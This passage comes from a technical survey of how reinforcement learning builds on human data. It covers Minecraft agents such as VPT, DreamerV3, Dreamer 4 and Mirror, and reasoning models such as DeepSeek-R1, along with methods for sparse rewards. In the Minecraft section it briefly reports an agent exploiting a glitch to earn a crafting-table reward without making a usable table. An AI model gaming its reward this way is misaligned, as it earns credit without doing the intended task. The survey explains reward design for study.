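2. A network learned to infer each action from the frames before and after it. On recordings it had not seen, it got 90.6% of key presses right.
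3. The researchers collected about 270,000 hours of online video, filtered it down to 70,000, and used the network to label every frame with an action.
4. A policy learned to imitate these videos, predicting each action from the earlier frames only.
5. The policy then imitated a smaller set of about 3,000 hours, showing the first minutes of new games.
6. Reinforcement learning continued from there, with rewards for collecting items.

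Labelling is easier than imitation because the labelling network's input includes what happened after each action. If a block breaks, the player was probably attacking it, whereas predicting the next action requires guessing what the player intends to do. Baker and colleagues estimate that 100 hours of contractors' play, costing about $2,000, would have been enough to train the labelling network.

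Imitation alone did not get far. After the fourth stage, the policy made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

The goal of the last stage was to get a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes. Baker and colleagues wrote the reward function by working backwards from that goal, adding whatever each item requires. They also added coal, torches and some spare logs, which they expected to be useful.

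| Items | Reward |
|---|---|
| Logs, planks, sticks, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, furnace | 1 for the full quantity of each |
| Coal, torches | 2 for the full quantity of each |
| Iron ore, iron ingots, iron pickaxe | 4 for the full quantity of each |
| Diamonds | 8 for every three, without limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | 8 each, without limit |

For example, the full quantity of planks is 20, so each of the first 20 planks earns 0.05 points. A player can collect 24 points before finding a diamond.

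Such rewards can mislead a learner. The fastest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down after making the wooden pickaxe, but this leaves behind the crafting table that the stone pickaxe requires. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also describes a VPT agent that exploited a glitch to earn the reward for a crafting table without producing a usable one.

The outcome depended heavily on the policy that reinforcement learning started from:

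| Starting policy | What it learned to obtain |
|---|---|
| Random | Almost nothing; it never collected logs reliably |
| Imitation of all the videos | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| The same, plus early-game videos | Iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxes in 2.5% |

Contractors trying to make a diamond pickaxe got these last three items in 57%, 15% and 12% of 10-minute games. The random policy had the same item rewards as the others but got just occasional sticks from breaking leaves, so with these controls the rewards were not enough without human play. In Go, by contrast, a program could start from random moves because every game has a winner.

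As with AlphaStar, the learner also needed a penalty for departing from the imitation policy. Without it, the learner got no further than crafting tables, probably because it lost skills such as making a pickaxe before it had progressed far enough to be rewarded for them. Baker and colleagues weakened the penalty throughout training, to about 14% of its original strength by the end, so the learner became freer to depart from human habits.

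### Practising inside a learned model

DreamerV3 found diamonds without recordings of human play. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes three networks that train together. The *world model* compresses what the player sees into a short code. Given the code and an action, it predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the return.

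The actor practises on sequences that the world model generates, starting from situations in the program's past play. Each sequence lasts about 15 steps, less than a second of game time, and the critic estimates the rewards that would follow. In the real game, the actor plays without looking ahead, and the world model learns from the new experience. AlphaGo Zero also practised on imagined moves, but it had the exact rules of Go, whereas DreamerV3 had to learn how Minecraft works.

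Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 ten times from different random starting points. Each run lasted 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, and took nine days on one GPU. All ten found at least one diamond. Three standard algorithms, PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow, found none with the same rewards and number of steps.

However, even at the end of training, DreamerV3 got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. Episodes lasted at most 30 minutes, so each run included at least 2,800 of them. A policy that succeeded 0.4% of the time throughout would almost certainly find a diamond in that many attempts, so an agent can find a diamond in every run and still be very unreliable.

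### What DreamerV3's designers supplied

The version published in *Nature* in 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describes DreamerV3 as the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch "without human data or curricula". This is correct if human data means recordings of play and a curriculum means an ordering of training tasks. But people still supplied a good deal of help, as the 2023 version explains:

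- The learner earned 1 point the first time in each episode that it obtained each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond. It also gained or lost 0.01 for each heart of health.
- It received exact counts of what it was carrying, and a record of the most it had held of each item, which showed which milestones it had reached.
- It could craft an item with a single action, instead of opening a menu and dragging the ingredients into place.
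- A block-breaking setting from earlier work removed the need to hold a key down for a long time, which is difficult for a policy that acts partly at random.
- The software held the jump key down for 200 milliseconds, because a shorter press did not make the player jump.

The milestone rewards partly describe the solution, because they single out 12 items that lead to a diamond from the more than 400 in Minecraft. They do not specify where to find the materials, how many the learner needs, or the order in which to get the items. But the game enforces most of the order. For example, a learner cannot make an iron pickaxe before it has iron. The rewards therefore work much like a curriculum, since the learner can master collecting logs first, then making planks, and so on.

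The milestone rewards were probably essential. DreamerV3 used a discount factor of 0.997, which gives a discount horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds. At the start of an episode, a diamond 24,000 steps away would be worth about 5 × 10⁻³² of its full value. Without other rewards, the learner would have practically no reason to prefer chopping a tree to standing still, even after it had once found a diamond. According to Baker and colleagues, people often need over 10,000 steps to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe, so the diamond reward is discounted to almost nothing even at the previous milestone. This may be one reason diamonds remained so rare.

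Milestone rewards can also distort the goal. Ignoring discounting and health, a policy that always gets the first 11 items but never a diamond earns 11 points. A policy that finds a diamond half the time and dies after eight items the other half earns 10 on average. The first policy scores higher, although only the second ever completes the task.

The easier controls may have mattered as much as the rewards. VPT's random policy got stuck at the first log, which takes 60 consecutive attacks, and DreamerV3's block-breaking setting removes that obstacle. DreamerV3's success therefore does not show that a world model could have replaced VPT's videos. But PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow also had the easier controls, so the controls do not explain DreamerV3's advantage over them.

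### Dreamer 4 learns without playing

A partly trained robot can damage itself or its surroundings, so it would be useful to learn from recordings without practice in the real environment. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) set this as a challenge in Minecraft in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their program, Dreamer 4, trained on 2,541 hours of the VPT contractors' play without interacting with the game.

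It first trained a world model on the recordings. It then learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining a log or placing a furnace. Finally, it practised these tasks by reinforcement learning inside the world model, with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy. Practice runs started from moments in the recordings, much as Salimans and Chen's learner started from saved states, but did not require a simulator that could be reset.

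The researchers tested several versions on 1,000 hour-long games each:

| Version | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, imitation only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| World model and imitation, without tasks | 38.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| World model and imitation, with tasks | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| The same, plus practice in the world model (Dreamer 4) | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 was the first program to learn to find diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone. It found them in seven games, or 0.7% of those it played. Practice in the world model clearly helped, since the imitation policy never found a diamond.

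Adding tasks also made a large difference, raising the success rate for iron pickaxes from 0.1% to 16.9%, and practice then raised it to 29.0%. During the test, the program followed a list of 25 instructions written by people, beginning with 10 logs and 20 planks and ending with diamonds. The program had learned to carry out each instruction. The list was still more explicit help than DreamerV3's milestone rewards, because it included both the order and the quantities.

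Danijar Hafner, who led both projects, said that Dreamer 4 was still far from human-level play, according to InfoQ (2025).

### Planning in video

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Mirror, a system that uses a video model as its planner. The model learned from 2,946 hours of Minecraft video to generate the next moments of skilled play from the current screen. A second network infers which actions would produce those moments. When this second network learned from recordings that included the players' actions, with no practice in the game, Mirror found diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4. If the comparison uses Dreamer 4's published rate of 0.7%, Mirror's rate is about 5%.

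In another version, the second network started with no knowledge of the controls and learned by playing:

1. The planner generates a short video of what should happen next.
2. The second network guesses the actions, and the program carries them out with some random variation.
3. The network learns which actions led to what actually happened, even if that differed from the plan.
4. The planner makes a new plan from the resulting situation.

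When the program cannot yet do something, such as mining its first block, the planner keeps proposing it until a random variation works. The network then learns the action and the program moves on. On the 20-step walk, the program would search for one correct action at a time instead of all 20 at once.

This version made an iron pickaxe using Minecraft's ordinary controls and rules, without rewards or recorded actions. Ryu and colleagues say no earlier program had done so. It still depended on human play, because the planner learned what should happen at every stage from videos of people playing.

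*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) also uses milestone rewards. The task is to make an iron pickaxe, but a program can earn 110 of the 140 available points without making one.

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four language model agents that had diamonds within two hours and finished the game in 27 hours. The agents wrote programs for a software library that can walk to a point or dig up a block on command, and they read the results as text. They needed no milestone rewards, but they also didn't have to learn how to hold down a button or recognise a tree.

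### Which results are comparable

| System | Human play | Intermediate rewards | Changes to the game | Interface | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 1,962 hours with actions, 70,000 hours of video | 13 items | None to the rules | Screen, keyboard and mouse | Diamonds in almost 20% of 10-minute games |
| VPT from a random start | None | 13 items | None to the rules | Screen, keyboard and mouse | No reliable supply of logs |
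| DreamerV3 | None | 11 items, plus health | Easier block breaking and jumping | Screen, item counts, one-step crafting | Diamonds in 0.4% of games of up to 30 minutes |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours with actions | 19 tasks, plus a written plan | None to the rules | Screen, keyboard and mouse | Diamonds in 0.7% of 60-minute games |
| Mirror, from recordings | Video and recorded actions | None | None | Screen, keyboard and mouse | Diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4 |
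| Mirror, by playing | 2,946 hours of video | None | None | Screen, keyboard and mouse | An iron pickaxe |

The fairest comparisons are within a single project. VPT's random and pre-trained policies had the same rewards and controls, so the difference between them is good evidence for the value of the videos, although Baker and colleagues ran each version only once. The comparison of DreamerV3 with the three standard learners is also fair. If anything, it favours the standard learners, because the researchers tuned them but left DreamerV3 on its default settings.

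VPT's 20% and DreamerV3's 0.4% are not comparable. VPT learned from human videos and used harder controls, and its reinforcement learning stage used about 17 billion frames, roughly 170 times as many steps as DreamerV3. Running DreamerV3 with a keyboard and mouse, or VPT's random policy with DreamerV3's easier controls, would show how much of the difference comes from the interface.

Dreamer 4 and the imitation-only VPT were evaluated on the same test, but only Dreamer 4 was given a sequence of tasks to follow. The version of Dreamer 4 without tasks is the closest match to VPT, and it made far more stone pickaxes than VPT but hardly any iron ones. Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT, but that figure counts all 270,000 hours of video that the VPT project collected. VPT's policy imitated only the 70,000 hours that passed the filter, which is about 28 times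 as much as Dreamer 4 used.

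## Reasoning models: is a pretrained network a blank start?

VPT learned Minecraft from 70,000 hours of video, but language models start with far more human material. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released two models trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in writing before answering. DeepSeek began reinforcement learning on R1-Zero straight after its initial training on text, but first trained R1 on a few thousand worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes both models, and *Nature* published a version of the paper later that year.

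The "Zero" in R1-Zero recalls AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves, but R1-Zero began as a network already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books.

### How a language model becomes a reinforcement learner

In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token of existing text. The resulting base model gives a probability to every possible next token, so it is already a policy. During reinforcement learning, each token it writes is an action, and a checker rewards the final answer. Yang and colleagues point out that adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The discount factor is usually 1, so a correct answer earns the full reward even after thousands of tokens of working.

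DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 rounds, each with four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
2. Simple rules score the answers. A correct result earns a reward, and so does putting the working and the result in the required places.
3. The software compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of all 16 answers to the same question, and calculates (r − mean) / standard deviation.
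4. Training makes the tokens of answers with positive scores more likely and those of answers with negative scores less likely.

This method is GRPO, a relative of PPO that uses the group's average in place of a critic. Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct. Each correct answer scores about 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it scores 3.87 and the others −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing about how to solve that question, just like a learner on the 20-step walk that has never reached the end.

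R1-Zero was rarely in that position, at least on problems like those in its main test. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for high-school students. If it had a 15.6% chance on every problem, 16 attempts at a problem would include at least one success 93% of the time. The true figure must be lower, because some problems are much harder than others. Random tokens, however, would practically never succeed, since choosing from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens at random would produce a particular sequence of ten only once in 10⁵⁰ attempts on average.

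Pretraining can shorten the effective horizon by replacing random rollouts with rollouts from the base model. Suppose a task requires ten particular tokens in order. With random rollouts, its effective horizon is about 10. If the base model, given the right next token, completes the rest of the sequence one time in six, about 16 rollouts per candidate token are enough, and the horizon falls to about 1.2. This is a simplified example, since real answers are much longer and can take many forms. It also understates how much pretraining helps, because GORP would still try all 100,000 tokens at every step, while a language model mostly samples the few that pretraining has made likely.

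### What R1-Zero learned

By the end of training, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME problems in a single attempt, and 86.7% when graded on its most common answer across several attempts. Its answers also became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The model went back over its work or tried another approach more often, though nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

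*DeepSeek-R1* describes a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait" as an "aha moment". The word was rare early in training and became much more common after round 8,000. At round 8,200, the developers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped, so the new limit may have caused part of the increase in "wait".

R1-Zero also had serious faults. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and general questions. R1's developers addressed these faults in four stages:

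1. They fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. They applied reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for the proportion of words in the right language.
3. They fine-tuned the base model again, on about 600,000 reasoning examples generated by the model from stage 2 and 200,000 examples of other tasks.
4. They applied reinforcement learning once more, with additional rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

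The initial examples came mostly from R1-Zero. The developers sampled its solutions, kept those that were correct and readable, and had people and another language model rewrite them in a conversational style. As in Go-Explore, the system produced its own demonstrations, although people then edited them.

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
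| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics competition) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

The first examples greatly improved instruction following, but they did not make the model better at mathematics than R1-Zero. Even the finished R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese competition and the science test. Stage 1 started from the base model, not from R1-Zero, so a few thousand examples raised the AIME score from about 16% to 59.0%. This suggests that the base model already had much of the necessary skill and that the examples mainly taught it to use that skill.

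### Is "zero" the right word?

There is a reasonable case for the name R1-Zero. DeepSeek skipped the usual imitation stage because it argued that human solutions often omit the checking and rethinking that a model needs to learn. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correctness and format of answers then raised the model's AIME score by 62 percentage points.

Pretraining is itself imitation on a huge scale. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including a "significant volume of reasoning trace data". Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model had therefore been trained on many worked solutions, by people and by other models, before reinforcement learning began.

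One experiment applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B. This model was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its training text could not have included that model's output. After reinforcement learning it solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Long reasoning can evidently develop without examples from an earlier reasoning model. But Qwen2-Math-7B was not a blank start either, because it specialises in mathematics.

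In the other experiment, reinforcement learning produced no meaningful improvement on AIME with two early base models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 16 billion. DeepSeek concludes that base models need to be large enough to benefit. Since Qwen2-Math-7B also has 7 billion parameters and did improve, a model's pretraining data probably matters as well as its size.

Memorised test problems are unlikely to explain the results. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with test questions, though this would not catch paraphrases. R1 also solved 75% of the problems in AIME 2025, which took place after its training.

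The name "Zero" is therefore accurate in that R1-Zero was given no worked examples between pretraining and reinforcement learning, but it wrongly suggests that the model started with no knowledge of the task. R1-Zero's starting point was closer to that of the original AlphaGo, which first learned by imitating people, than to that of AlphaGo Zero.

### Does the base model already contain the answers?

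If pretraining supplies the solutions, reinforcement learning might only make the model choose them more often. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, they sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

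Training can raise a model's pass@1 while leaving it unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
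| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models were better with few attempts, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds. In one experiment, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics and tested it on problems it had not trained on:

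| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 rose mostly in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell mostly after that. The same base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and a different trained version of it solved 19, all among those 23.

A model may reach the right number by luck if it has enough attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. The pattern also appeared in programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is very hard.

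"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that current reinforcement learning methods leave a model's reasoning within the limits of its base model. In its account, pretraining makes rewards possible to find but also keeps the search close to familiar solutions. An attempt that departs from what the base model would normally write is likely to be nonsense and earn no reward, so training makes such attempts even rarer. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem.

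Not all of the paper's results fit this conclusion. On MATH500, an easier test, models trained with six different reinforcement learning algorithms all scored slightly above the base model at pass@256. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is also of little use without a way to pick out the right answer. Raising pass@1 from 10% to 28% is a real improvement even if it adds no new solutions.

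### When reinforcement learning does add something

*ProRL* (2025) argues the opposing case, that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. The experiment in the table above lasted only 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. But pass@256 fell as training went on, so more of the same training would probably not have helped.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) explains how both sides can be right. It tracked individual problems, counting one as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeded. Some became solved during training, but others became unsolved, and these losses increasingly cancelled the gains. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both tests. Training only on easier problems could lower it. A problem may still be within the model's reach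 after eight failures, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt fails eight times in a row 92% of the time.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise attributes most of its method's advantage to preserving the ability to solve problems the base model could sometimes solve. It recommends reporting how many of these problems a trained model can no longer solve, as well as its final score.

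A limitation of all these comparisons is that nobody knows exactly what a commercial base model has read. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by pretraining small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. The problems were short stories about, for example, the animals in a zoo, and each needed between 2 and 10 operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right. The effect of reinforcement learning on pass@128 depended on the difficulty of the problems:

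- On problems of 2 to 10 operations, which pretraining had covered, it raised pass@1 but not pass@128.
- On longer problems, it raised pass@128 if the model practised on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. The gain was as large as 42 percentage points, and there was also improvement on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model could hardly ever solve.

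They then varied how often a second kind of story appeared in pretraining, always in problems with only two operations. When these problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the text, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skill to the new setting. At 1%, it transferred well, even to problems with 20 operations. The model therefore needed a small amount of prior exposure to the new setting, but did not need to have seen full solutions in it.

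These models had only 100 million parameters, and arithmetic stories are much simpler than competition mathematics. Still, the experiment suggests a good explanation for the conflicting results. Yue and colleagues mostly tested standard mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, so there was less room for improvement.

The dispute continued through 2026. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning changes a model's outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that a suitable curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

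Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on what the base model can do. Qu proposes measuring, before training, how often the model produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each necessary skill separately. If it can do both, reinforcement learning mainly makes its successes more reliable. If it has the skills but rarely combines them, training may teach it a new combination. If it lacks some of the skills, it probably needs more examples first.

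The second case can fail too. In Qu's experiments with three small language models, some versions performed each skill reliably but did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of examples that combined the skills was enough for reinforcement learning to produce substantial gains.

The most convincing account so far seems to be that reinforcement learning can add ability when a model occasionally succeeds at something it has not mastered, but often adds only reliability. It is less certain how far this holds for the largest models, because Yue and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, and R1-Zero has 671 billion.

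### The dense reward inside a demonstration

Reinforcement learning usually gives a language model one reward for an entire answer, whereas a worked example provides the right token at every step. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that a model fine-tuned on such examples also contains a reward for each token. The proof treats the model's raw score for each token as a Q-value. Writing π(a | s) for the probability of token a after text s, and s′ for the text with that token added, they get

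log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is a reward that explains the demonstrator's choices, and V is a value calculated from the model's scores. The last two terms are potential-based shaping, with V as the potential and no discounting, so the log-probabilities work as a dense reward with the same best policies as r.

Using log-probabilities directly as rewards would teach the model to write short answers, because they are never positive and each extra token usually lowers the total. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability that the model gave the same token halfway through fine-tuning. A token whose probability rose from 0.3 to 0.6 in the second half gets a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, and one whose probability fell from 0.02 to 0.01 gets about −0.69.

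One of their examples asks how much a worker earns for 45 hours at $10 an hour, with overtime after 40 hours at 1.2 times the normal rate. The right answer is $460. They changed the overtime rate in a correct solution from 1.2 to 2.2, which gave $510. The reward was low at the first digit of the wrong rate and changed little for most other tokens. A checker that looked only at the final answer would have penalised the whole solution.

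They then trained four models with this reward, using the same prompts as in fine-tuning, and all four improved on tests of instruction following. The demonstrations evidently contained information that imitation had not fully used. But r is based on what the demonstrators did, not on whether they were right, so a mistake that is common in the examples could earn a high reward. The guarantee is also weak for long answers. If the recovered reward is wrong by up to ε per token, the guaranteed improvement shrinks by 2Hε for an answer of H tokens. For 500 tokens and ε = 0.01, it shrinks by 10.

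### How much imitation to do first

The model that scores highest after imitation is not always the best starting point for reinforcement learning. Qu cites work by Kang and colleagues in which higher scores after fine-tuning were sometimes followed by lower scores after reinforcement learning. Pass@k with a large k predicted the final scores much better. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) also reviews evidence that too much fine-tuning encourages memorisation and limits exploration.

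*PriFT* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned with a method called DFT was stronger than one given ordinary fine-tuning, but improved less with reinforcement learning, especially at pass@16. This is likely because DFT had concentrated the model's probability on a narrower set of solutions, leaving less to discover during reinforcement learning. The paper's own method kept more variety in the model's solutions and had the best results overall.

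The evidence is less clear on how long to fine-tune. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that early versions of a fine-tuned model can be better starting points than later ones. But *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that, on an artificial task, stopping too early left the model unable to generalise during reinforcement learning. Once fine-tuning reached about 2,000 steps, the gains from reinforcement learning rose sharply, and further fine-tuning did no harm.

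The content of the examples may explain some of this disagreement. According to another survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models that first learned separate skills then generalised to unfamiliar problems through reinforcement learning, while models that first imitated complete solutions generalised poorly. Gandhi and colleagues, whose work Qu also reviews, found that models improved more if they already tended to check their work, backtrack and set subgoals. More pretraining on text rich in these habits helped models that lacked them.

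For small models, imitating a stronger model can work better than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained a base model with 32 billion parameters for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it solved 47.0% of the AIME 2024 problems. The same base model solved 72.6% when it was instead trained to imitate 800,000 examples generated with R1. DeepSeek first had to train a much larger model to produce those examples.

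Penalizing a model for moving away from its starting policy also has a different effect here than in the games. AlphaStar and VPT needed such a penalty because without it they lost skills they had copied from human play. When Yue and colleagues added a similar penalty to a language model's training, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 fell considerably. DeepSeek used a weak penalty and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move far from its base model over the course of training.

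## Problems a language model never solves: hints and partial credit

GRPO, the method behind R1-Zero, scores each attempt against the average of its group, so a language model that fails every attempt at a problem learns nothing from it. In a group of eight with one success, the correct attempt scores 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If all eight fail, each scores zero. Training for longer, or on more such problems at once, does not help, because every score is still zero.

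If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only about one in 125 groups of eight attempts will contain a success. Training software often discards the groups without one to save compute. Hard problems like this are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, 32 attempts at each problem in a large mathematics dataset, and it solved fewer than half of them even once.

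### More randomness and easier problems

Qu and colleagues collected hard problems, each of which this model had failed 128 times in a row. In fresh attempts the model was right 0.57% of the time, and at that rate a run of 128 failures happens about half the time, so "never solved" is slightly too strong. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore make some progress on these problems, but slowly.

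They first tried three ways of making the model explore more:

- **An entropy bonus**, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more possible next tokens. The model's choices became so random that it never recovered, and it solved about as many hard problems as with ordinary training.
- **A higher limit on how far one update can raise the probability of a rare token.** This was meant to help the model learn from rare successes, but it also increased randomness without solving more problems.
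- **A reward based on pass@k**, which counts a group as successful if any attempt in it succeeds. This did worse than the ordinary reward. It cannot help a group with no successes, and when there is one, it shares some of the credit with the wrong attempts.

Another idea is to mix in easier problems, in the hope that the model will learn skills it can use on the hard ones. With this mix, the number of hard problems the model could solve rose faster at first, but levelled off below what it reached by training on hard problems alone.

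To find out why, Qu and colleagues trained a model on two problems, one easy and one hard. An easy problem on a similar subject helped slightly, but an unrelated one that the model found equally easy greatly slowed progress on the hard problem. They attribute this to *ray interference*, the tendency of a learner to keep improving on problems where it already earns rewards at the expense of those where it doesn't. A model that solves an easy problem 30% of the time will succeed at least once in 94% of its groups of eight attempts, compared with only 4% for a hard problem it solves 0.57% of the time. Both problems share one network, so the easy one determines most of the changes to it.

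A group of failures may still contain some information. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that when a model failed at a problem it later solved, more of its uncertainty came in the opening part of the answer than when it failed at a problem it didn't later solve. Therefore, when every attempt in a group fails, their method, NAPO, gives the largest penalties to those in which the model was most uncertain early on. The reasoning is that the model still had plausible alternatives there, and a penalty can push it towards one. NAPO raised pass@256 by 10.0 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 on AIME 2025, or about three and two more problems solved on tests of 30 problems each.

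### A few lines of someone else's solution

POPE, which stands for Privileged On-Policy Exploration, gives the model a hint during training:

1. For each hard problem, the researchers take a solution written by a person and cut it off at several evenly spaced points. They keep the shortest opening from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
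2. They add this opening to the prompt, with an instruction to study it and continue from there.
3. The model trains on equal numbers of guided and unguided versions of the problems. The only reward is for a correct final answer.
4. At test time there are no hints.

This resembles Salimans and Chen's reverse curriculum for Montezuma's Revenge, except that the starting point stays fixed. The model also trains only to continue from the hint, not to reproduce it.

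The table shows results on the hard training problems and on two 2025 competitions, AIME and the more difficult HMMT. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@16.

| Training | Hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6%, 7.4% | 48.1%, 77.3% | 29.1%, 53.0% |
| 256 hard problems | 13.6%, 32.9% | 49.6%, 81.4% | 31.0%, 63.8% |
| The same, with hints | 15.5%, 42.5% | 53.1%, 82.6% | 37.8%, 67.5% |
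| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2%, 23.8% | 57.2%, 82.5% | 37.2%, 62.8% |
| The same, with hints | 14.3%, 38.9% | 58.8%, 83.9% | 38.1%, 67.2% |
| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2%, 25.1% | 61.9%, 83.8% | 37.0%, 60.1% |
| The same, with hints | 14.0%, 36.4% | 62.0%, 84.3% | 40.5%, 70.4% |

The paper's introduction highlights an improvement on AIME 2025 from 48% to 58% at pass@1 and from 77% to 83% at pass@16, using hints and a mixture with 256 easy problems. Most of that gain came from the easy problems, since the same mixture without hints reached 57.2% and 82.5%.

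Hints made a much larger difference on the hard problems, where they almost eliminated the interference. Adding 1,000 easy problems cut pass@1 from 13.6% to 2.2% without hints, but only from 15.5% to 14.0% with them. The model had trained on these problems, so results on HMMT are better evidence that it learned something general. Hints raised pass@16 on HMMT by 10 percentage points when the mixture included 1,000 easy problems.

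The same human solutions were useful as starting points, but training the model to imitate them hurt its performance. Its pass@1 was 2.0% on the hard problems and 33.9% on AIME, where the base model scored 48.1%. Qu and colleagues think this is because people write solutions in a very different style from the model's own reasoning.

### Why practice with hints helps without them

Training a model from the middle of a solution can make it better at starting from the beginning, and the 20-step walk shows part of the reason. If a hint supplies the first 10 steps, a random learner completes the walk once in 1,024 attempts, instead of once in about a million without the hint. Once it has learned the last 10 steps, it can complete the whole walk without the hint if it guesses the first 10 correctly, which again happens once in 1,024 attempts. Learning the walk in two halves therefore takes about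 two thousand attempts instead of about a million.

On a hard mathematics problem, however, the model might never write anything like the hint by itself. Qu and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning models often revisit earlier steps. When the model continues from a hint, it may restate the hint's ideas, check them or try a different approach from near the beginning. Training then rewards reasoning from positions that the model could also reach without the hint.

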